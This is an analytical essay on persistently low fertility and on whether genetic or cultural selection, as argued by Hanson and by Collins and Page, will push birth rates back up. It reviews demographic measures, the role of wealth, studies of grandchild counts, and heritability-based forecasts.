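# Low fertility in rich societies and whether selection will restore pro-natal values

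## The claim that selection will undo low fertility

In most rich countries and many poor ones, each generation now has too few children to replace itself. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, report that the world's average birth rate fell from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today, and that two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below 2. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say they think humanity as a whole is now probably below replacement, which no war or pandemic had ever caused.

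A population whose fertility stays below replacement will shrink, but some argue that evolution will reverse the decline. People differ in how many children they have, and children tend to resemble their parents, so the descendants of people who want large families should make up a growing share of each generation until births rise again. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued this most fully, in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* and on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In the post *How Long Will Population Fall?* he describes his colleague Bryan Caplan as sure that selection will soon end the fall, and says that he doubts the timing himself.

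### How demographers count births

Newspapers usually report the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she experienced a given year's birth rates at each age. Demographers calculate it by adding up that year's rates for women of each age, so it does not measure how many children actual women have over their lives. Cohort fertility is the average number of children that women of one birth cohort have had by the end of their childbearing years. The full count for women born in 1990 will not be available until 2045, according to Our World in Data's *Why the total fertility rate doesn’t necessarily tell us the number* (2025).

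The total fertility rate and the number of children each cohort eventually has can differ for years. Our World in Data gives the example of a hypothetical population in which every cohort averages two children per woman. In 2023, half of the women who had planned a birth that year postpone it to the next, except those too old to wait. The total fertility rate falls to 1.1, then rises to 2.9, but every cohort still averages two children. Something similar happened in Japan in 1966, when many couples avoided having a child under the unlucky "fire horse" sign. In Sweden, the total fertility rate has fluctuated widely since the middle of the last century and was about 1.5 in 2022, while successive cohorts still had about two children per woman, even as they started families later.

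Selection depends on how many children people have over their lifetimes, so cohort fertility is the relevant measure, and a few years of higher annual rates are weak evidence. Geruso and Spears argue that pro-birth policies can change the annual rate substantially without much changing how many children women have over a lifetime. They also report that where cohort fertility has fallen low, it has not so far recovered.

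Replacement level is the fertility at which a generation just replaces itself. It is slightly above two children per woman because parents have slightly more boys than girls and some girls die before they can have children. Where child mortality is low, it is about 2.1. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the global figure nearer 2.2.

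Births fell toward this level during the demographic transition, the historical shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Typically deaths fell first, the population grew fast, and then births fell. Nothing in that process guaranteed that births would stop falling at 2.1, and in most rich countries they fell further. Hanson stresses how odd this looks to an evolutionist. In farming societies richer people tended to have more children than poorer ones, but industrial societies had fewer children even as they became many times richer than any farming society.

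### What selection requires

Natural selection occurs whenever three conditions hold: individuals differ, parents pass some of the differences to their offspring, and individuals with certain traits survive and reproduce more than others (W. W. Norton, *The Components of Natural Selection*). In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated the inheritance condition more exactly, as a requirement that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2007, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*).

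Some couples have six children and others have one, but this difference can raise fertility in later generations only if the six go on to have more children than average themselves, which is a demanding condition. If they have the usual number, the large family has added people to the next generation without changing how many children its members tend to have.

Children can take after their parents through genes or upbringing. Heritability, the usual measure of genetic influence, is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. It depends on the population's environment, so an estimate from a time when couples had little control over births may be a poor guide to a time when they have a great deal. In cultural transmission, people learn norms and habits from others. It can be vertical, from parents, or horizontal and oblique, from other sources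 such as friends, teachers and television.

Unlike a gene, a norm that lowers fertility can spread through people who have no children. The Catholic priesthood has required celibacy for centuries and recruited from other people's families. The Shakers, an American sect that also gave up sex, ran short of converts and have almost died out. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected more generally that norms that turn people away from parenthood free their time for teaching and preaching, which spreads the norms, and that culture changes much faster than genes do. Another reader answered that the Amish, a Christian people in North America who keep their distance from modern life, have other norms that keep out the low-fertility ones.

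### The dreamtime argument

Hanson calls the present era a "dreamtime", a short stretch of history in which wealth lets people live by beliefs and values that a poorer world would punish. He first made the case in a blog essay, which already pointed to "contrarian subgroups like Hutterites", a communal Christian people with large families, as the Overcoming Bias post *Dreamtime Drift* recalls fifteen years on. In lines that First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes, he pictures distant descendants shaking their heads at people who took "far less than full advantage of the reproductive opportunities our wealth offered". *The Age of Em* turns the thought into a forecast. With its unspoken premise about inheritance written in, the reasoning runs:

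1. Wealth relaxes old social pressures. Farming required people to do much that did not come naturally to them, and religion, conformity and the fear of want kept them at it. The Overcoming Bias post *Forage vs Farm Future* argues that such pressures weigh less on the rich, who drift back toward the ways of foragers.
2. People then follow values that lower fertility. The culture of the world's elites honours professional success above parenthood, Hanson writes in the Overcoming Bias post *The Insular Fertile Future*, and mass media carry that standard everywhere.
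3. This is maladaptive: people leave fewer long-run descendants than they could. Hanson allows that early in the demographic transition smaller families may have led to more grandchildren. Today, he thinks, fewer children clearly means fewer grandchildren.
4. Fertility varies between people and between groups, and children inherit part of the difference.
5. Unless someone controls reproduction worldwide, the more fertile lines grow as a share of the population until the low-fertility pattern is gone.
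6. The same logic holds for minds that can be copied, such as brain emulations, hypothetical software minds made by scanning particular human brains.

The forecast could be right even if the explanation of how low fertility arose is wrong, since selection acts on differences in family size whatever caused them. The history matters only because rising wealth may keep lowering everyone's fertility, in which case selection would have to raise it faster than wealth lowers it.

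The claim depends far more on inheritance. *The Age of Em* lists only variation and differential selection as what evolution needs, omitting inheritance, which is the condition in dispute for family size. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that forecasters have left out a force that pushes births up. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, accept that families pass on their fertility but deny that this is enough. When Hanson compared the two papers, a co-author of the first replied on Overcoming Bias that his question about a rebound above replacement was fair. The co-author also argued that anyone who expects culture to keep births low must explain how it can offset an effect that accumulates with every generation.

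Hanson doubts the timing because selection did not visibly reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or the last few centuries of falling fertility. He finds it suspicious that its effect would become strong just now. Readers gave two replies. The first was that Rome's population as a whole may have been roughly stable, with only the elite limiting their families. The second was that before modern birth control, marriage usually brought children whether or not the couple wanted them, so an inherited desire for parenthood had little effect on family size. The second reply is stronger because it explains why the past could be a poor guide even if Rome did shrink.

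Selection would have plenty of time to act. *The Insular Fertile Future* estimates that seven billion people whose numbers halved every two generations would take roughly 1,600 years to die out. The blog post *Perpetually Declining Population?* responds to a projection that annual births will fall below ten million in 300 to 600 years, arguing that evolution toward higher fertility would show itself long before then. In the Overcoming Bias post *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson's default forecast is that the world economy will decline for several centuries, starting in about forty years, and that population will recover through the growth of "insular high-fertility subcultures". He concedes in the Overcoming Bias post *Bow To Our Future Overlords* that few groups have ever managed the necessary isolation. When a reader of Overcoming Bias objected that he was extending straight lines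 into the future, he agreed that the projection was naive and said he did not think it very likely, only more likely than any other specific scenario.

### Maladaptive, bad and pro-natal

"Maladaptive" here means leaving fewer long-run descendants than an available alternative would, which is not necessarily bad. When Hanson was challenged on Overcoming Bias about his claim that culture is getting worse, he answered that by "worse" he just meant less adaptive. *The Age of Em* grants that adaptive behaviour can harm the world as a whole. The book also cites research in which criminal convicts had more children than other people, mostly because they had more partners, but that is not a reason to recommend crime.

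When a reader of Overcoming Bias doubted that values can be judged by whether they are adaptive, Hanson replied that a lineage without adaptive behaviour soon dies out, so whatever people want for their lineage depends on such behaviour. This argument applies only to people who want something for their lineage. A woman who prefers having one child and working in a laboratory to having five children has made no mistake by her own standards.

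The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), urged people to put their own goals ahead of the interests of their genes. Hanson answers that defying selection does not stop it. People who choose small families are still subject to it, and people like them become rarer. Partial controls only change its direction, since a limit on births favours whoever is best at getting round limits. To halt it, someone would have to govern nearly all reproduction on Earth, which he thinks is far beyond present abilities. His argument is hard to fault when applied to genes but weaker when applied to values, because values can outlast the childless people who hold them as long as other people's children keep adopting them, as the Catholic priesthood illustrates.

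A rise in births would not necessarily mean a return of pro-natal values, the preferences and norms that favour having many children. Selection spreads any heritable trait that goes with more surviving offspring. A wish for a big family is one such trait, but others might be carelessness with contraception, a readiness to marry young, or obedience to a church that forbids birth control. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that enjoying sex was once enough to produce children but no longer is, so any heritable trait that makes people want children directly will be very strongly selected for. That is plausible, but the research on convicts suggests that at least one route to more children has nothing to do with wanting them.

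In Hanson's scenario, the winning groups need insularity as much as they need large families. Insularity is the degree to which a group limits its members' exposure to outside norms. Hanson does not expect a recovery in births to end "cultural drift", his term for change in shared norms that selection no longer keeps close to what is adaptive. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* he writes that even a world repopulated by the Amish would probably drift again.

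### Four questions for any case

A small calculation shows how much depends on inheritance. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 women, 950 average 1.5 children and 50 average four. If half of all children are girls, every girl grows up, and daughters have families the size of their mothers', the first generation of daughters has about 712 women in the low-fertility group and 100 in the high-fertility group. By the third generation, each group has roughly 400. The total falls to 734 in the second generation, then rises, passing 1,100 by the fourth.

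Now suppose that half the daughters of large families take up the majority's habits instead. The 50 mothers in the high-fertility group have as many children as before, including 100 daughters, but 50 of those daughters leave, so the group stays at 50 in every generation. The total population shrinks toward 250.

A group's growth depends on how large its fertility advantage is, measured by cohort fertility rather than the figures for a single high year, and on how much of that advantage its children keep as adults. For a religious community, the second factor is largely retention, the share of children raised in the group who stay in it, or keep its fertility pattern, as adults. The two factors multiply, so in the simplified population above, a group that averages four children must keep more than half of them to grow without converts, and a group that averages three must keep more than two-thirds.

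The advantage may not last. The calculation held family size at four in every generation, but a community can retain all its children as members and still see its families shrink toward the size of its neighbours'. Selection is also slow. A human generation takes about thirty years, which puts the crossover in the first version of the calculation some ninety years away, and Hanson himself writes on Overcoming Bias that differential fertility "takes centuries to impose its discipline". Norms, laws and technology can change many times in that span. Software can be copied much faster, so the same crossover could happen there before the surrounding norms had changed at all.

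## The worldwide fall in fertility and the role of wealth

The dreamtime argument starts from two claims about history, that wealth brought fertility down and that the fall is maladaptive. The first claim matters for the forecast because, if wealth lowers fertility, people in a poorer world should have more children even without selection. But if schools, employers and shared norms lower it, a country could become poor again and still have small families.

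### Rich farmers and their heirs

Historical research supports Hanson's claim about farming societies. According to Colleran et al. (2015), the wealthy typically had higher fertility before the demographic transition, during which this advantage shrank or reversed. The anthropologists Kaplan and Lancaster explain in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility* how this pattern arose in preindustrial Europe. Wealthier people were more likely to marry, married younger and had more children. Rich women also gave their infants to wet nurses. Intense breastfeeding makes ovulation less likely, so the rich women could give birth almost every year, while the wet nurses' births were about four years apart.

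But as good land ran out, these wealthy families left the estate to one heir and steered the other children into monasteries, convents or unmarried life. They were limiting reproduction to protect the family's position well before industrialisation, and Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that this may already have left the parents with fewer descendants.

During the demographic transition, richer families cut their births first and poorer ones followed, until income made little difference to family size, though education still did. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school averaged 2.77 children, compared with 1.95 for those with a bachelor's degree and 1.43 for those with a graduate degree. Kaplan and Lancaster attribute nearly all of this gap to later marriage and a longer wait between marriage and the first birth.

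### Why parents chose smaller families

The standard economic explanation comes from Gary Becker, who treated parents as choosing both how many children to have and how much to spend on each. The total cost is roughly the number of children multiplied by the spending per child, so a third child costs more for parents who plan to pay for every child's university education than for parents who plan to pay for none. Higher income can then reduce births. If a couple's budget for children doubles but the amount they want to spend on each child triples, they can afford a third fewer children.

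Kaplan and Lancaster explain why parents wanted to spend more on each child. Employers began to reward schooling with much higher pay. In 1958, American men with graduate degrees earned roughly 2.3 times as much as men with only an elementary education, and by 1990 the ratio was above 3.5. Fewer children died, so parents were less likely to lose what they had invested. Educated parents could also teach their children more in the same time, which gave better-off families a reason to change first. As governments built schools and improved public health, poorer families gained the same reasons to invest more in each child, and better contraception made it easier for them to limit births.

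Competition for status can push spending on children higher still. In Kaplan and Lancaster's description of the labour market, the best-paid jobs go to the people who acquire the necessary skills most cheaply, the next best to the people ranked just below them, and so on. The skills a child needs therefore depend on the skills other children have. If every family buys another two years of schooling, nobody's rank changes but every child costs more. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of evolutionary explanations, describes potentially unlimited investment of this kind as a feature of wage-labour markets.

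Both mechanisms explain why a couple might stop at one or two children. They are less useful for explaining childlessness, since someone who wants a highly educated child must have at least one. Childlessness is an important part of the recent fall in fertility. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, document its rise across cohorts and extend Becker's model to include social norms. They argue that parenthood has lost its central place in adult life as norms about work, leisure and gender have changed and people have found more to do besides raising children.

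Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) suggest in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction* that such norms come from whom people talk to. In a traditional community, many conversations are with relatives, who have a genetic interest in one another's children. Cheap transport and jobs away from home have brought people into much more contact with colleagues, friends and strangers, who have no such interest. If relatives encourage childbearing even slightly more than other people do, norms should shift toward smaller families as relatives' share of conversation falls.

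To test whether relatives give such encouragement, Newson and colleagues recruited 379 women, nearly 80 per cent of them British. Each read one of 16 versions of a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman, Barbara, whether to have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in half the versions and her friend in the others, and Nicola's age and circumstances also varied. The participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion. When Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, the odds of favouring pregnancy were about a quarter as high among women who wrote as her mother as among those who wrote as her friend. When raising a child would be easy, the odds were about twice as high among those who wrote as her mother, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself.

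The result fits the idea that mothers care about whether a daughter can raise a child successfully. But it appeared only in the participants' own opinions. The replies they wrote for Barbara did not differ measurably between mothers and friends. This is a serious gap, because the theory is about what people tell each other. Newson and colleagues respond that people do try to influence their families over time, if not immediately and formally.

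Their mathematical model shows why a weak bias could still matter. As an illustration, if a society's ideal family had six children and each generation lowered the ideal by a tenth, it would be about 3.5 after five generations and 2.1 after ten. The model is also important for Hanson's forecast because it includes natural selection against small-family norms. If people learn enough from non-relatives, those norms spread anyway, and births can keep falling.

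Economic change seems to have come before the change in ideas. The economist Tom Vogl concludes from a review of research on the transition that new ways of thinking about children affected when fertility fell, but spread after technology and economics had already changed the costs and benefits of raising children. He also finds that falling child mortality reduced births but not the number of surviving children, so it cannot by itself explain why families became smaller.

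Attitudes have since changed very fast. Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, find that the largest contributor to a decade's fall in intended fertility was a weakening belief, especially among less-educated women, that men and women need children to be fulfilled. Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, cites a survey in China in which the share of young women with no desire for children rose from about 5 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2023. Eleven years is less than half a generation, so differences in who had children could hardly have produced that change. The women must have learned the attitude from one another or from the society around them.

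### Hanson's account of cultural drift

In his later writing, Hanson puts less weight on wealth and more on how cultures evolve. He treats a culture somewhat like a species. Its members share norms that no individual can easily change, and cultures with better norms outlast the others. This process keeps norms adaptive only if there are many cultures, bad ones fail fairly often, and each changes slowly enough for selection to weed out its mistakes.

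In a passage that a reader quotes on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that all of these conditions have weakened. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, because of health, wealth and peace. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who campaign for large cultural changes that mostly have nothing to do with adaptive pressures. Mistakes, including low fertility, then accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

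Readers of Overcoming Bias disputed how uniform the world is. One pointed to the rise of China, America's retreat from internationalism and the growing differences between online communities. Another answered that people in those communities still live under the same laws, which limits how differently they can live. A third noted that Roman Europe, Catholic Europe and the late nineteenth century each had a fairly uniform elite culture that later broke apart. Hanson accepted that such trends fluctuate but said the movement toward a single world culture is clear over centuries.

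Another objection was that ideas reproduce by passing from person to person, so selection among them can take days instead of centuries. Slavery, for example, lost support without most of its supporters dying. This is a good reason to doubt that cultural selection has weakened in general, but it gives little reason to expect fertility to recover. Ideas that win converts can lower births, as priestly celibacy does, so fast selection among ideas could even be part of why births fell.

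Drift also doesn't explain why fertility fell rather than rose. If norms change without selection to guide them, some should shift toward larger families. Hanson can reply that a single world culture can drift in only one direction, which happened to be toward smaller families. The other mechanisms explain the direction better, since costly schooling and conversations with non-relatives both push people toward having fewer children.

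### The fall in poorer countries

In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) study fertility using data on 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. The United Nations puts the world's total fertility rate for 2026 at about 2.23, but recent birth counts from Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines were lower than it had projected. With corrections of this kind, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate a rate of at most 2.19, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news report on the study. That is just below the global replacement level of about 2.2, and they warn against treating 2026 as the exact year when world fertility fell below replacement.

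One statistical model divides each country's fertility into a component that all countries share and a trend specific to that country. The shared component peaked in 1978. Fertility is falling today because of the national trends, of which 219 point down and none is levelling off. The fall has been strongest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. In 2025 the total fertility rate was 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and 1.52 in Brazil.

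A worldwide cause can look like separate national trends if it reaches countries at different times. If the same change reached Thailand twenty years before it reached Tunisia, a model with one shared component could assign much of its effect to the two countries' separate trends. Tyler Cowen suggests on Marginal Revolution that birth control may be such a cause, acting with long delays because it has been much harder to obtain in practice than superficial accounts imply. The model's results are therefore consistent with either 219 local explanations or one worldwide explanation that arrived at different times, though they count against any cause that affected every country at once.

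*New Paper* (Sawyer, 2026) quotes Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick on three popular explanations for the fall in fertility. They think smartphones have sped up the fall more than caused it. High house prices make renters poorer but owners richer, so they could either lower or raise fertility. The third explanation is changing preferences and norms, which they accept "more by elimination than by conviction".

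They also offer their own conjecture, which they call modernity. In this account, large organisations and formal credentials now structure adult life, making it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Both have also changed women's position outside the home faster than men's inside it. Low fertility has spread even to low-income countries because this way of life has spread there.

A small change in behaviour is enough to lower average fertility considerably, because family size changes by whole children. Suppose that of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three. They average 1.8 children. If 25 instead have none, 25 have one, 45 have two and 5 have three, the average falls to 1.3, although two is still the most common number of children.

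The conjecture is so broad that few cases could disprove it, since almost every country has become more modern in this sense and has fewer births. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick present it as speculative. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi also find that no single factor can explain every fertility transition, or even one transition from start to finish. They treat how economic, medical and cultural causes interact as the main unsolved problem.

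Women in poor countries still have more children on average than women in rich ones. The St. Louis Fed's *Declining Fertility Rates across the World* (2026) ranks countries by income per person in 1960, excluding China because of its one-child policy, and compares the poorest fifth with the richest. The gap was about three children per woman in 1960 and less than one by 2023. Fertility fell in both groups but remains above replacement in the poorest. Some of the countries that were poorest in 1960 may have grown much richer since, so the narrower gap does not by itself show that fertility fell without economic growth.

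### What is left of the claim about wealth

Other comparisons fit less well with a simple effect of wealth. Thailand and Singapore both had a total fertility rate of 0.87 in 2025, though Singapore is several times richer. Thompson points out that Tokyo's rate is higher than those of Mexico City, Bogotá and Santiago. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) find in *Demographic Transitions* that later transitions ran much faster than early ones, and that by the late twentieth century countries were starting them at widely different income levels. Fernández-Villaverde (2026) writes in *The Luxury of Children* that the old pattern has reversed, and many wealthier people and countries now have higher fertility than many poorer ones.

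The speed of economic growth may affect fertility more than the level of wealth. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, traces much of the fall in fertility to women's greater autonomy combined with men's reluctance to give up traditional roles. Women who doubt that a husband will share the work at home delay having children, often too long, or have none. In related work, Goldin finds that the countries with the lowest fertility grew rapidly after long stagnation, so their economies changed much faster than their citizens' beliefs. On this account, two equally rich countries can have quite different birth rates because one became rich more suddenly.

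Hanson could still defend the weaker claim that people may need only a modest level of wealth to ignore the old pressures to have children, and that beyond this level other things determine how few they have. Even Colombia, which is poor compared with Singapore, is very rich compared with any farming society. These comparisons are consistent with that claim, but they contradict both the idea that each further rise in income lowers fertility and the resulting worry that selection must outpace economic growth forever.

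The weaker claim fits less well with Hanson's long-range forecast, in which the world economy declines for centuries. If modest wealth is enough to sustain low fertility, the decline would have to be very deep before poverty brought large families back. Until then, any recovery would have to come from selection or new norms. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound as women have some of the births they postponed. They think fertility might hold near 1.5 children per woman in northern Europe and around 1.2 in Latin America, and that probably only very religious societies will sustain 1.8. They add that artificial intelligence could change this, as could "shifts in population composition", which is the process Hanson relies on.

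### Counting grandchildren

Whether low fertility is maladaptive is a separate question from what caused it. Even in a population below replacement, people may each be leaving as many descendants as they can. Researchers can test this by checking whether people in the same society who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. They might not, if children from large families got so little schooling and money that they had trouble starting families themselves.

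Kaplan and his colleagues found that among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, those with the most children, more than twelve, also had the most grandchildren, although the most common number of children was two. In modern societies, children from large families tend to get less education and earn less, but Kaplan and Lancaster report that this does not reduce the number of children they later have. They cite similar evidence from several other data sets in Europe and the United States.

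*Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, by Collins, summarises a Swedish study in which Goodman, Koupil and Lawson followed the descendants of 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of high-status parents with few children had better school marks, more university education and higher incomes for up to four generations, but these advantages did not lead to more descendants. Collins concludes that the high-status families had fewer children than would have been best for their long-run fitness, apparently giving up descendants in exchange for status.

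These studies support Hanson, with some limits. Parents of large families may differ from their neighbours in religion or temperament, and pass the difference on. A couple who had two children might therefore not have tripled their grandchildren by having six. This weakens the case that having only two was an evolutionary mistake, but not the case for selection, which requires only that large families go on to produce large families. High status might also help a family survive a famine or a war that kills mostly the poor, but the Swedish families lived through a century in which their country had neither.

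One evolutionary explanation for how such behaviour could arise is adaptive lag. As long as sex reliably led to births, there was little selection for wanting a specific number of children, and contraception arrived too recently for that to change. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* classes adaptive lag and Kaplan's theory of investment in skills among the explanations that treat low fertility as not adaptive.

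The sociologist Hopcroft (2018), in *Is Fertility After the Demographic Transition Maladaptive?*, objects that fitness is always relative to the rest of the population. Someone who has two children in a country where the average is 1.2 increases their share of the next generation's genes, even as the population shrinks. She also argues that researchers should study men and women separately. When they do, they find that men with more wealth and income have more children than other men, even in societies with very low fertility. She concludes that men's fertility cannot count as maladaptive.

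Much of richer men's advantage in fertility may come from being more likely to marry. The Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich* cites census research on American men aged 46 to 55. Income explained 2.5 per cent of the variation in whether men born between 1890 and 1910 had ever married, and around 20 per cent for men born in 1973. High-income American women still tend to have fewer children than low-income women. Among men, selection may therefore favour traits that help them earn money and find a wife, which need not include a wish for a large family.

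Hopcroft is right that fitness is relative, but the Albuquerque comparison is relative too, because it compares men with large families to men with small ones in the same city. A rich man with three children may leave more descendants than a poor man with one, yet fewer than if he had had six. Whether his behaviour is maladaptive depends on whether he could have had six. Hopcroft says that men do as well as they can within the constraints of modern society, and one of those constraints is finding a woman who wants that many children. She leaves the question open for women, whose completed fertility varies little with status in both high- and low-fertility societies.

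## A forecast from twin studies that birth rates will rise again

A recovery in births would be easiest to predict if children inherited their parents' family size through their genes, because children can give up their parents' religion or leave their village but can't change the genes they inherit. Most twin and family studies attribute between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in family size in modern low-fertility societies to genetic differences. Collins and Page used those estimates to forecast that births will rise again this century.

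### How researchers estimate the heritability of fertility

According to Collins and Page, the biologist Ronald Fisher estimated in 1930 that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. A woman gets half her genes from her mother and about a quarter from each grandmother, so if only genes mattered, the grandmother's figure would be half the mother's, and it is close to that. Fisher put the heritability of fertility at 0.4, roughly double the mother's figure, because a mother supplies only half of her daughter's genes.

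According to *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012), Fisher took the halving as a sign that the inheritance was almost entirely biological. The halving does count against simple imitation, because if daughters just copied their mothers to some degree, each extra child a grandmother had would predict only 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.04, more children for her granddaughter. But a religion or a social class could produce the same halving as genes if about half of its effect on family size survived from one generation to the next.

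Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins end up with more similar numbers of children than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. In the simplest version, heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations. Suppose family sizes correlate at 0.40 among identical twins and 0.25 among fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.30. The shared home accounts for another 0.10 of the variation, and the remaining 0.60 comes from everything that differs between two twins, including luck.

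This method assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins, except where their genes make them so. Critics have objected that identical twins might have similar families because they look alike and so attract partners at similar ages. In reply, Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, cite studies of twins who were wrong about which kind they were. These pairs tend to be as similar as their true type would predict. Studies of siblings, half-siblings and cousins also reach conclusions about fertility similar to those of twin studies. The method also assumes that people do not choose partners who resemble them genetically. If they do, fraternal twins share more of the relevant genes than the calculation allows, and the estimate of genetic influence is too low.

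The most informative results come from *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen, 1999), a study of Danish twins born in 1870–1910 and 1953–64. For women, the heritability of fertility was near zero before the demographic transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Genes accounted for about 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in fertility among women born in 1880–90 and after 1955, but much less among those born before and between those periods. For men, genes generally mattered less and the shared home mattered more. Collins and Page also cite a median heritability of 0.33 for the contemporary United States and an average of around 0.2 across studies up to 1999.

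### Why heritability rose as births fell

Before these studies, many researchers assumed that the heritability of fertility would be close to zero. If a gene variant had reliably led to more surviving children for hundreds of generations, nearly everyone would carry it by now, so it could not explain why one woman has more children than another. The genetic differences that remain should mostly be ones that used to have little effect on reproduction.

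A new environment can make those differences matter. Collins and Richards give the example of a gene variant that reduces how much salt the body retains. It made no difference in Africa but spread quickly when people moved to cooler regions, where retaining salt was harmful. Contraception may have made differences in the desire for children matter in the same way. Before it, a woman who longed for babies and a woman indifferent to them might both have had seven, but with the pill the first might have three and the second none.

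Social freedom can have the same effect. If the village and the church decide when a woman marries and what she does afterwards, her own inclinations have little influence on how many children she has. Kohler and Rodgers argue that looser norms and wider opportunities in education and work allowed inherited differences in ability and preference to affect family size more.

The heritability of fertility can rise in a new environment and fall again in a later one. Kohler and Rodgers write that Danish heritability went "from essentially 0 to .40 and back again" within very short periods. A forecaster who fixes heritability at one value until 2100 assumes a stability it did not have in Denmark.

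### From heritability to a forecast

Animal breeders use a simple formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how fast a trait will change:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the parents of the next generation exceed their own generation's average. If a herd averages 20 litres of milk a day and the farmer breeds only from cows that average 25, the differential is 5. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation should average 21.5 litres.

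Large families supply more of the next generation than small ones, which has the same effect as a breeder choosing the parents. Collins and Page measure this effect by taking the average family size among children and subtracting the average number of children per woman. The average among children is higher because it counts a family with five children five times and leaves out childless women.

To calculate the gap, they assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is 1.6 children, out of 1,000 women about 202 have none, 323 have one, 258 have two, 138 have three and 79 have four or more. Together they have 1,600 children, who belong to families with an average of 2.6 children.

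If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the average child grows up in a family with exactly one more child than the average family, whatever that average is. A family of size *i* contributes *i* children, who each grow up in a family of size *i*, so the average child's family size is the mean of *i*² divided by the mean of *i*. A Poisson distribution with mean *f* also has variance *f*, so the mean of *i*² is *f*² + *f*. Dividing by *f* gives *f* + 1.

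Collins and Page set heritability at 0.3, the middle of the usual range. Fertility then rises by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 in each of the six five-year steps that make up a generation in their model. A country with a fertility rate of 1.6 reaches 1.9 after thirty years and 2.2, just above replacement, after sixty, and under the equation the rate keeps rising after that.

They inserted this rule into the method that the United Nations uses for its population projections. In the standard version, a country that has completed the demographic transition fluctuates around a long-run average. In theirs, its fertility climbs. Their median results for the end of the century are:

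| | Standard model | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World total fertility rate | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe's total fertility rate | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America's total fertility rate | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| Europe's population | 660 million | about 800 million |

Africa's forecast hardly changes, because most of its countries had not yet entered the stage at which the new rule applies. Collins and Page estimate a less than 5 per cent chance that world population will stabilise this century. The extra births would do little to ease the cost of ageing. In Europe, the number of working-age people per person over 65 would still fall from 3.5 to 2.0, rather than to 1.7. When children also count as dependants, the ratio is about 1.0 with or without the extra births.

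### Why the rise could be slower

The Poisson assumption makes selection fast. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* notes that Collins and Page did not use the actual distribution of family sizes, though it adds that research has found the Poisson pattern a good fit. The assumption matters most where many couples have exactly two children. Among the same 100 women, who average 1.8 children and half of whom have exactly two, the average child comes from a family of about 2.2 children. The gap between that figure and the women's average is 0.42, instead of 1 under the Poisson assumption, so a heritability of 0.3 raises fertility by only about 0.13 children per woman each generation.

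More childlessness widens the gap again, to 0.62 when a quarter of the women have no children and the average is 1.3. Actual populations are moving in both directions, with more childlessness and smaller families among mothers. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?*, a blog post that summarises Geruso and Spears, reports their estimate that childlessness accounts for 37 per cent of the fall in cohort fertility between women born in 1956 and those born in 1976, in the countries with good data. Smaller families among mothers account for the rest.

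Using heritability may also overstate the speed of the rise. The next generation's fertility rises to the extent that the children of large families have more children themselves. Fisher measured this effect directly at 0.21, although he put heritability at 0.4. With a gap of one child, his figure implies a rise of 0.21 per generation. At that rate, a country at 1.6 would need over seventy years to reach replacement, compared with fifty in Collins and Page's model. If the gap were also as small as 0.42, the rise would be less than 0.1 per generation, and even a country starting at 1.8 would need more than a century.

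### What births have done since

Collins and Richards proposed that a broad return to fertility above replacement had already begun. The total fertility rate of developed countries had risen from 1.56 in 1995–2000 to 1.66 in 2005–10. They argued that immigration could not explain this rise, since births had also risen in Japan, which has few immigrants.

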